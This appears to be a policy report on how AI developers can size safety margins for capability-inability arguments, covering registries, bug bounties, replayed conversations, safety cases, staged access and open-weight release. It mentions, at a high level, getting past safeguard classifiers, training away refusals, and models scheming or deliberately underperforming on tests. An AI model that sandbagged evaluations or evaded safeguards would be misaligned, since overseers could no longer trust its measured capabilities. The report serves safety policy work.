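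Stein also proposes checking whether a tool acts or only reads, how broad a setting it works in, how high the stakes of its work are, and how widely people use it. A tool that can only transfer one cryptocurrency works in a narrow setting, for example, while one that gives an agent control of a whole browser works in a broad one. A regulator can use these features to pick out the few tools worth a closer look from the tens of thousands that appear.

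Registries have an advantage over a developer's own monitoring because an MCP server works with many models, including open-weight ones. But registry data is a rough signal, since download counts don't show whether a tool is used and criminals may keep their best tools private. The EU's Code of Practice lists software repositories and public forums among the places where developers can look for new patterns of use, so developers and regulators could follow the same sources.

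Developers can also pay people to tell them what they find. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which rewards anyone who finds a worrying way around its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds these at least as well as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. The company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

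If automated search does as well as hundreds of outsiders, a developer could find before release many problems it now learns about afterwards. But Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covers only one kind of discovery. The bounty pays for getting past a filter, which is easy to confirm. A reward for better elicitation would need a safe test that stands in for the dangerous task, and it might encourage people to develop techniques nobody would otherwise have looked for.

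### What a developer can undo

When the developer of a hosted model learns of a dangerous technique, it can respond without removing the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed three temporary measures: blocking certain answers, switching to a weaker model for a particular subject, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. A developer can also give the full model only to users it has vetted. These measures affect few customers if the danger is limited to one subject, such as virology. They are harder to apply in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing.

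A developer can remove a browser or a payment connector from its own app, but many customers connect to the model through a programming interface and run the scaffold on their own computers. The developer doesn't control which tools those customers attach. It can only refuse to answer or limit how much each account can use. A limit on tokens would make long attacks slower and more expensive, although an attacker with several accounts could partly get around it.

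The last resort is to withdraw the model. Under the 2025 policy, if temporary measures weren't enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the threshold until it had the required safeguards. The current policy has no such rule. Anthropic can still choose to withdraw a model, but outsiders can no longer use a written commitment to determine when it should.

Most of these measures fail for open-weight models. The developer can't read conversations on someone else's computer, and it can't block answers, limit use or take the model back. Users can also train away refusals. Anthropic noted in 2025 that its tests of safeguards might be impossible to pass for a model whose weights were public. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor and ban its customers, but they can then download the weights and run the model themselves.

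Some ways of noticing a gain still work for open-weight models. Anyone can follow registries, test a model with new scaffolds and pay for discoveries. Outside researchers can do this more thoroughly than with a hosted model because they have the weights. They can use what they learn to warn defenders, persuade a registry to remove a dangerous tool and influence the next release.

### Can past conversations predict future uses?

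In 2026, OpenAI introduced Deployment Simulation, a method in which it replays past conversations to a new model before release and examines the responses. This addresses a weakness of ordinary tests, which use neat, short problems, while users send half-finished documents, change their minds and connect odd combinations of tools. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, and real conversations contain fewer signs of a test.

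Replays are most useful for finding fairly common problems. Suppose OpenAI replays 100,000 conversations and finds no cases of a particular dangerous behavior. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^100,000, or about e^(−100,000p). This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000, so OpenAI can be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than that. But across 100 million real conversations, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost 3,000 cases.

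That calculation depends on future conversations resembling past ones, but better elicitation changes how people use a model. People wrote the old prompts for an older model. They left out requests they knew it couldn't handle and divided long jobs into pieces it could manage, so a replay shows how the new model handles the old way of working. When a stronger model arrives, people try larger jobs and gradually stop giving help it no longer needs.

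Recorded conversations are also harder to reuse for testing agents, because a recording contains only the results of commands that the old model ran. If the new model runs a different command, the tester has to rebuild the original files and websites or have another model make up a plausible result. The more the new model's approach differs from the old model's, the less of the recording is usable, and a new capability is most likely to appear in those cases.

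Replays can still capture know-how that already exists. If users have been loading a skill or an MCP server into the old model, it will appear in their conversations, so the new model will be tested with it before release, and the test will include some of the gain that users would get on the first day. A replay might have shown how much the pivot-table skill helped if it had been popular with users of an earlier model, but if nobody had written it yet, the replay would have shown only failed workbooks.

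OpenAI could get more from the method by continuing to use it after release. It could collect conversations in which users of one model had unusual success, and replay their prompts and skills on its other models. This would show whether a technique one customer found makes several models more dangerous, and the results could prompt a new round of testing before the next scheduled report. The method could shorten the delay between a discovery and the response, but it can't remove the delay, because someone has to use a workflow before OpenAI can replay it.

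## How large an allowance should a release decision make?

The allowance has to cover any added capability that people might get from a model before its developer can notice and respond. For a hosted model, that means several months of new techniques, so the allowance can be fairly small. For an open-weight model, it has to cover every technique that anyone finds for as long as copies remain in use. That allowance may have to be so large that only weak models qualify for release, unless new techniques soon stop improving a fixed model.

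An inequality makes the two cases easier to compare. An inability argument holds if

measured capability × elicitation gap × later gain < danger level.

The measured capability is what the testers found, and the danger level is the capability at which the model could do the harm being assessed. We express the elicitation gap as how many times more capable the model would have been with the best methods that existed on release day. The later gain is the further improvement from methods that people find before the developer's response takes effect. If we measure capability in compute-equivalent terms, a model at one third of the danger level would need three times its training compute to reach it.

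As an illustration, suppose a model tests at one third of the danger level. The argument then holds if the gap and the later gain multiply to less than 3. Suppose also that the gap is 1.5, that new techniques double the model's capability every year, and that the developer tests again after six months and needs another month to respond. Over those seven months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(7/12), or about 1.5, so the product is about 2.2 and the model passes. If new techniques instead improved capability fivefold a year, the product would be about 3.8 and the model would fail.

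Now suppose the developer releases the weights and people use the model for three years. Even with yearly doubling, the product is 1.5 × 2^3, or 12, so the model would have to test below one twelfth of the danger level to pass.

The inequality also implies that a margin M lasts 12 × ln(M/e) / ln(g) months, where e is the elicitation gap and g is the yearly gain.

| Gain per year | Gap × later gain after 7 months | Gap × later gain after 3 years | Months until a threefold margin runs out |
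|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3-fold | 2.8 | About 40 | 7.6 |
| 5-fold | 3.8 | About 190 | 5.2 |
| 10-fold | 5.7 | 1,500 | 3.6 |

A threefold margin lasts seven months only if the yearly gain is below about 3.3-fold. The two published estimates fall on either side of this figure. Anthropic's informal estimate is threefold, while Lifland and colleagues estimate about fourfold to 40-fold. Neither is a measurement, so a developer could justify either decision by choosing the estimate that supports it.

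Multiplying the terms also assumes that they don't affect each other. Davidson and colleagues suspect that using several enhancements on the same task brings diminishing returns. If so, thorough testing before release would leave less to gain afterward, and the product would be too high.

### If the gains level off

A model with fixed weights can't keep improving at a steady rate forever. Davidson and colleagues think some techniques may produce one-time gains. Majority voting, for example, is an obvious way to choose among a model's answers, and there may be no method that is much better. They expect more room for improvement in tools, training data and the design of agents.

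A simple way to model a ceiling is to assume that the model still doubles in its first year, but that each year brings only half of the remaining improvement on a logarithmic scale. The later gain after t years is then 4^(1 − 1/2^t), which approaches 4. With the same gap of 1.5, the two assumptions compare as follows.

| Time since release | Gap × later gain with steady doubling | Gap × later gain if gains level off |
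|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 3 |
| 2 years | 6 | 4.2 |
| 3 years | 12 | 5.0 |
| Much later | No limit | Just under 6 |

The open-weight model still fails with a threefold margin. With a sixfold margin, it would fail after two years of steady doubling but would never fail if the gains level off. These two growth curves are almost the same for the first year, so a year of data might not show which one the model is following.

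Leveling off doesn't help the hosted model. More of the gain arrives early, so slightly more of it comes before the first re-test.

A lower ceiling would change the answer again. People who modified open-weight models seem to have used up most of the helpful approaches in about a month. If the later gain also stopped at 1.5 because helpful approaches ran out, the product would never exceed 2.25, and the open-weight model would pass with its threefold margin. The same model needs a margin of just over 2, of 6, or of 12 and rising, depending on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured. Davidson and colleagues suggest studying whether there is a ceiling, since a known ceiling would let policymakers predict how much more dangerous a released model could become.

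### Where the estimates can go wrong

Chance affects the measured capability, because the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Under METR's (2024) example protocol for testing whether a model could do dangerous work on its own, a developer who needs 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold should repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below it, or treat the model as above it. But METR expects most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold is in the right place, and more runs can't reduce that.

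The later gain is harder to bound because it comes in jumps. Davidson and colleagues found that a single enhancement often has a compute-equivalent gain above 5, which exceeds the whole threefold margin. Suppose one fivefold technique appears every five years on average, at random times. This is equivalent to a steady gain of 38% a year, which would bring the product to 1.8 after seven months, within the margin. But there is an 11% chance that the technique appears within those seven months and takes the model far past the danger level. A developer therefore has to estimate the chance of a large jump as well as the average rate of gain.

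The response may also take longer than planned. If the developer in the example needed six months to act instead of one, the total time would be a year, and even yearly doubling would use up the threefold margin.

These errors multiply. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that each of four quantities (the measured capability, the gap, the later gain and the danger level) is off by no more than a factor of 1.5 in the dangerous direction. If all four were that far off, the total error would be a factor of about 5. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, the developer can be 95% sure that the combined error is no more than a factor of 2.25. The hosted model with yearly doubling then has a central estimate of 2.2 and an upper limit of about 5, so it would need a margin of 5 instead of 3. But the errors may not be independent, since a rushed team could easily get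 several of the quantities wrong at once.

### What published safety cases leave out

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model's cyber capabilities pose no unacceptable risk. The developer first identifies the easiest ways the model could help an attacker, such as helping someone without technical skills find flaws in critical infrastructure. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for that work and shows that the model can't raise such a person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones.

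The argument depends on a claim that the testers didn't underelicit the model. Goemans and colleagues split this into two claims, that the testers made enough effort and that the model didn't deliberately underperform. They assume without further evidence that too little effort and deliberate underperformance are the only causes of underelicitation. But testers can also underelicit a model because nobody has yet invented the method that would reveal more of its capability.

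Goemans and colleagues recognize part of the problem and recommend that evaluators follow leaderboards, GitHub and new research papers to see how people enhance similar models. But some people keep their improvements secret, and a government might have private training data that the testers lack. For both cases, they propose a "sufficiently conservative" capability threshold to allow for later gains, but their template doesn't explain how to calculate one.

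Their template also includes a written plan for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline, both intended for new kinds of cyberattack. A developer could follow the same plan when someone publishes a better scaffold, even if nobody has used it in an attack.

Google DeepMind argued in its public safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and couldn't tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolds, tools and long-term memory. Without that information, a reader can't know whether the argument still holds when someone adds a new scaffold.

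The reviewers also wanted Google DeepMind to state how long the safety case would remain valid, justify that period, and say what behavior would show that the case no longer held. They were especially concerned because some of the abilities that would undermine the argument also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to improve them. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* already have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. For an inability argument, one such condition could be a public scaffold that raises the score on a specified test above a set level.

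Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model wasn't highly capable on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. A margin can't fully make up for this weakness, because if the tests measure the wrong thing, a model could score a factor of three below the danger level on them and still be above it in practice.

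Their review took six people three months at about a day a week. If an outside review has to finish before a developer responds to a new technique, those three months count toward the later gain. They would multiply it by 1.2 with yearly doubling and by 1.5 with fivefold yearly growth. A developer could save time by having reviewers approve the test and the planned response in advance.

Engineers who work on safety in other industries make a broader criticism. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly try to justify a finished system at release. In aviation or nuclear power, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the operator retires the system. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not simply because it passes its tests.

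This view suggests that developers could also widen the margin by changing the model before release. Feakins and colleagues mention altering the training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the knowledge isn't in the weights, users can get less of it out with better prompts. But a search tool or a detailed skill could put some of it back, so the developer would have to test the altered model with those too. A safety case that lasts until retirement is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because its developer can't retire the copies.

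### A fixed margin or a forecast

The simplest way to set the allowance is to use the same number for every model. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Davidson and colleagues cite, did this. Outsiders can check whether a developer followed such a rule, and the developer can't adjust the number to get the answer it wants.

METR's protocol includes a cautious example, a bound with an allowance of at least fourfold. METR thinks a model with a time horizon below one hour is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scales it up fourfold. To calculate the horizon, testers use seven levels of difficulty, with tasks at each level about four times as long as those at the level before. They add up the average success rates for the levels to get a total, L, and the horizon is 4^L / 60 hours. A model that scores 100%, 97%, 95%, 85% and 70% on the first five levels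 and zero on the last two has a total of 4.47, or a horizon of about 8 hours.

This scoring converts ordinary gains into a margin. In METR's 2024 experiment, a better scaffold added 8 percentage points. A gain of that size on each of three levels would raise L by 0.24 and make the horizon 1.4 times as long. On all seven levels, it would make the horizon 2.2 times as long. Developers can use this measure for tasks that require tools, where compute-equivalent gain is often meaningless.

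A developer can't use the one-hour limit to clear today's strongest models, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already exceeded it on a related measure. METR said in 2024 that it had no overall recommendation it could defend for models above the limit. Using a single number also means treating a hosted model that the developer tests every few months the same as an open-weight model that stays in use for years.

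A forecast avoids that problem because the allowance grows with the time the model will be exposed. METR's protocol allows a forecast. The developer measures the score, adjusts it for a certain number of months of further elicitation, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. But forecasting is hard because data is lacking, as Lifland and colleagues found when they tried it.

METR suggests running experiments to measure how scores rise with testers' effort. As an invented example, if each doubling of effort made the horizon 20% longer, and outside users together spent about 1,000 times as much effort as the testers, that would be about ten doublings, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6. So even if testers inside the company seem to see diminishing returns, the public could still find a lot more capability.

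Until such experiments exist, the most defensible choice may be a fixed margin for each kind of access, based on the high end of the forecasts. With the illustrative gap of 1.5, a sixfold margin would cover seven months of gains at up to about tenfold a year. For three years of open weights, a margin calculated the same way would be so large that only a weak model could be released, unless there is good evidence of a ceiling on gains.

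### More elicitation before release

Stronger testing reduces the elicitation gap. In the illustrative case with fivefold yearly gains, closing the gap completely would lower the product from 3.8 to 2.6, which is low enough for the hosted model to pass. For the open-weight model with yearly doubling, the product would fall only from 12 to 8, because testing with current methods can't remove the later gain.

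Goemans and colleagues describe a demanding version of this testing. Evaluators try different prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning on a set of practice tasks, and stop only when they see no more avoidable failures and further work brings diminishing returns. METR applies a similar standard, based on whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the results.

If a developer's team can't get much more out of a model in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed an easy trick, and progress in the field could later make such gains much easier.

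An open contest could reduce the first problem. The developer would give many outside teams access to the model before its general release and pay those who get the highest scores on harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. If each of ten independent teams had a 20% chance of finding an important trick, there would be an 89% chance that at least one team found it. Real teams read the same papers and copy the same scaffolds, so they aren't independent and the true figure would be lower. The organizers would also need to keep dangerous methods private, because spreading them would help people misuse the model.

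Fine-tuning gives evidence about a model's capabilities that prompting alone can't. This evidence matters most for open-weight models, because their users can fine-tune them too. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss covered gains from fine-tuning well, but not gains from scaffolds.

Goemans and colleagues think that how much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker, and that limited testing may be enough when the concern is an unskilled person. That was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because an unskilled person can download a scaffold or a skill that an expert wrote. Testers should therefore give even a hypothetical novice the best public tools.

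### Staged access and faster re-tests

A developer can also test more often, so that gains have less time to build up. With fivefold yearly gains, the threefold margin in the example lasts 5.2 months. If the response takes one month, testing every four months would keep the model within its limit. The developer could instead keep the six-month schedule and run an extra test whenever a technique produces a large gain on public benchmarks.

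The European Commission's chapter lists staged access among its examples of safety measures. A developer can hold back the weights at first, begin with vetted users, and admit more people as monitoring results come in. Fewer people can misuse the model in the early stages, and the developer learns how quickly users improve their results.

For an open-weight model, this lets the developer measure part of the gain instead of forecasting it. Suppose the developer in the example hosts the model for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights. If capability doubles in that time and the testers keep up with the best methods, they will find that the model has reached the danger level, and the weights can stay private. A developer who published on the first day would have learned this only after the weights were public. If the re-test finds almost no gain, that is some evidence that there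 is little more capability to find. But a small group of vetted users may find much less than the public would, and they can't experiment with the weights.

Staged access and re-testing reduce risk only if the company responds effectively to what it finds. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could occur before a monitoring team can react, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a successful model. Companies would find it harder to delay if they committed to specific actions at specific test scores, particularly if someone outside the company ran the tests.

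### Safeguards instead of inability

An inability argument, whatever margin it includes, works only while the model is below the danger level. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on such arguments, but that models would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. AISI similarly explained that capability tests were enough for the models of that time but that more capable ones would need other evidence. The strongest models have already crossed a dangerous threshold in cybersecurity, where OpenAI now puts Astra at its highest risk level.

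*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer pays testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. It adds the time an attacker would lose when it bans an account. It then combines the result with experts' estimates of how long an attack takes and how long novices would keep trying, to estimate how much harm the model adds.

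The developer keeps testing after release and acts before the estimated risk exceeds a set limit. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer can respond within a month, so the risk forecast for one month ahead has to be below the limit. This forecast plays the same role as the later gain in the inequality, but covers a much shorter period. If capability grows fivefold a year, it rises by 14% in one month and 156% in seven.

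Better elicitation can still weaken this kind of argument. Suppose a novice would need 20 weeks for an attack without AI and 8 weeks with an unprotected model, and that getting past the safeguards takes another 15 weeks. Using the model then takes 23 weeks, so it saves no time. If a new scaffold cuts the 8 weeks to 4, the total falls to 19 weeks, and using the model saves the attacker a week even though the safeguards work as well as before. A developer that relies on safeguards must therefore keep measuring capability, but it can respond to a gain by strengthening the filters instead of withdrawing the model.

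Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to hosted models, and safeguards like these don't restrict anyone who has the weights. They mention but don't develop another argument, that an open-weight model could offset its danger by making society more resilient. Developers of open-weight models therefore depend most on arguing that the model is unable to cause the harm, and the margin is hardest to set for that argument.

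### Could a wide margin do more harm than good?

A wide margin could keep a useful model from the public because of a danger that never appears. A twelvefold margin, for example, would rule out models that test at a tenth of the danger level, and the case for it depends on guesses about gains over several years. Goemans and colleagues point out that the acceptable level of risk should depend partly on a model's benefits, and the European Commission's chapter calls for proportionate measures.

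The evidence for a narrow margin is just as weak, however, so the uncertainty doesn't favor either side. What happens when a model fails the test matters more. METR suggests that the developer should usually pause and run better tests before taking expensive precautions. METR designed the protocol to take about a month and cost less than $2 million. If people would have used the model for a year, a month's delay reduces its benefits by roughly a twelfth.

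METR also warns that a developer under pressure to release might use this flexibility to design the new tests to give the answer it wants, so independent experts should examine them. The developer can also release a hosted model with stronger safeguards while testing continues. An open-weight model has no equally good compromise, although the developer can host it before releasing the weights.

Another objection is that competent testers may leave little capability for users to find. The best evidence for this is METR's 2024 experiment, in which OpenAI's own post-training helped about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and a better scaffold then added little. If the true gap were 1.1 and the yearly gain only 20%, the two would multiply to 1.9 after three years, and even the open-weight model would pass with a threefold margin.

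But METR expected "substantial headroom to remain." Its tasks weren't chosen to represent dangerous work, and OpenAI had probably trained the model less for such work than for ordinary tasks, which could leave more room for easy improvements. On the other hand, the study may have exaggerated the gain, because METR chose tasks partly on the basis that its agents were likely to differ on them. The experiment compared only methods available at the time, so it is better evidence that the elicitation gap was small than that the later gain will be small. It is therefore more reassuring about a hosted model's next few months than about an open-weight model's next few years.

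New models arrive so quickly that old ones may also seem unimportant. The Commission's chapter partly reflects this view by letting a developer skip a six-monthly update if a stronger model will come out within a month. If anyone can download a stronger model without safeguards, further gains on a weaker one probably add little danger.

That reply fails when the stronger model has better safeguards, because attackers may then prefer the older one. Most of the misuse cases Anthropic reported in 2026 involved models weaker than the best available. A developer can solve this by retiring the older model or adding the newer safeguards to it, but only if the older model is hosted.

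Defenses also improve, which raises the danger level over time. If they raised it by 50% a year, the open-weight model in the example would need a margin of about 3.6 after three years instead of 12. That is close to its actual margin of three, so evidence about defenses could matter as much as evidence about elicitation. Such fast improvement is more plausible for software defenses than for biological ones.

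Finally, waiting can hurt defenders. Until they have the model, they can't use it to find flaws, or develop the skills and scaffolds that make it useful. The developer also learns less about the later gain during a delay, because fewer people are looking for better methods.

Staged access removes much of this objection for hosted models, because developers can give defenders the model first, letting them install fixes before attackers get it. Who gets early access matters, because a program that admits only large technology companies does little to protect a small hospital unless those companies also fix the software the hospital uses.

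Open weights let defenders do things a hosted service may not allow, such as fine-tuning the model for unusual equipment or running it on confidential data without sending the data to another company. A developer could give the weights to a few vetted organizations first, but every additional copy makes a leak more likely, and a leak can't be reversed. If the main benefit is to defenders who could use a hosted version, the developer can hold back the weights while waiting for evidence about the later gain. If those defenders need the weights, the developer has to weigh a benefit that starts immediately against a risk that may keep growing for years.
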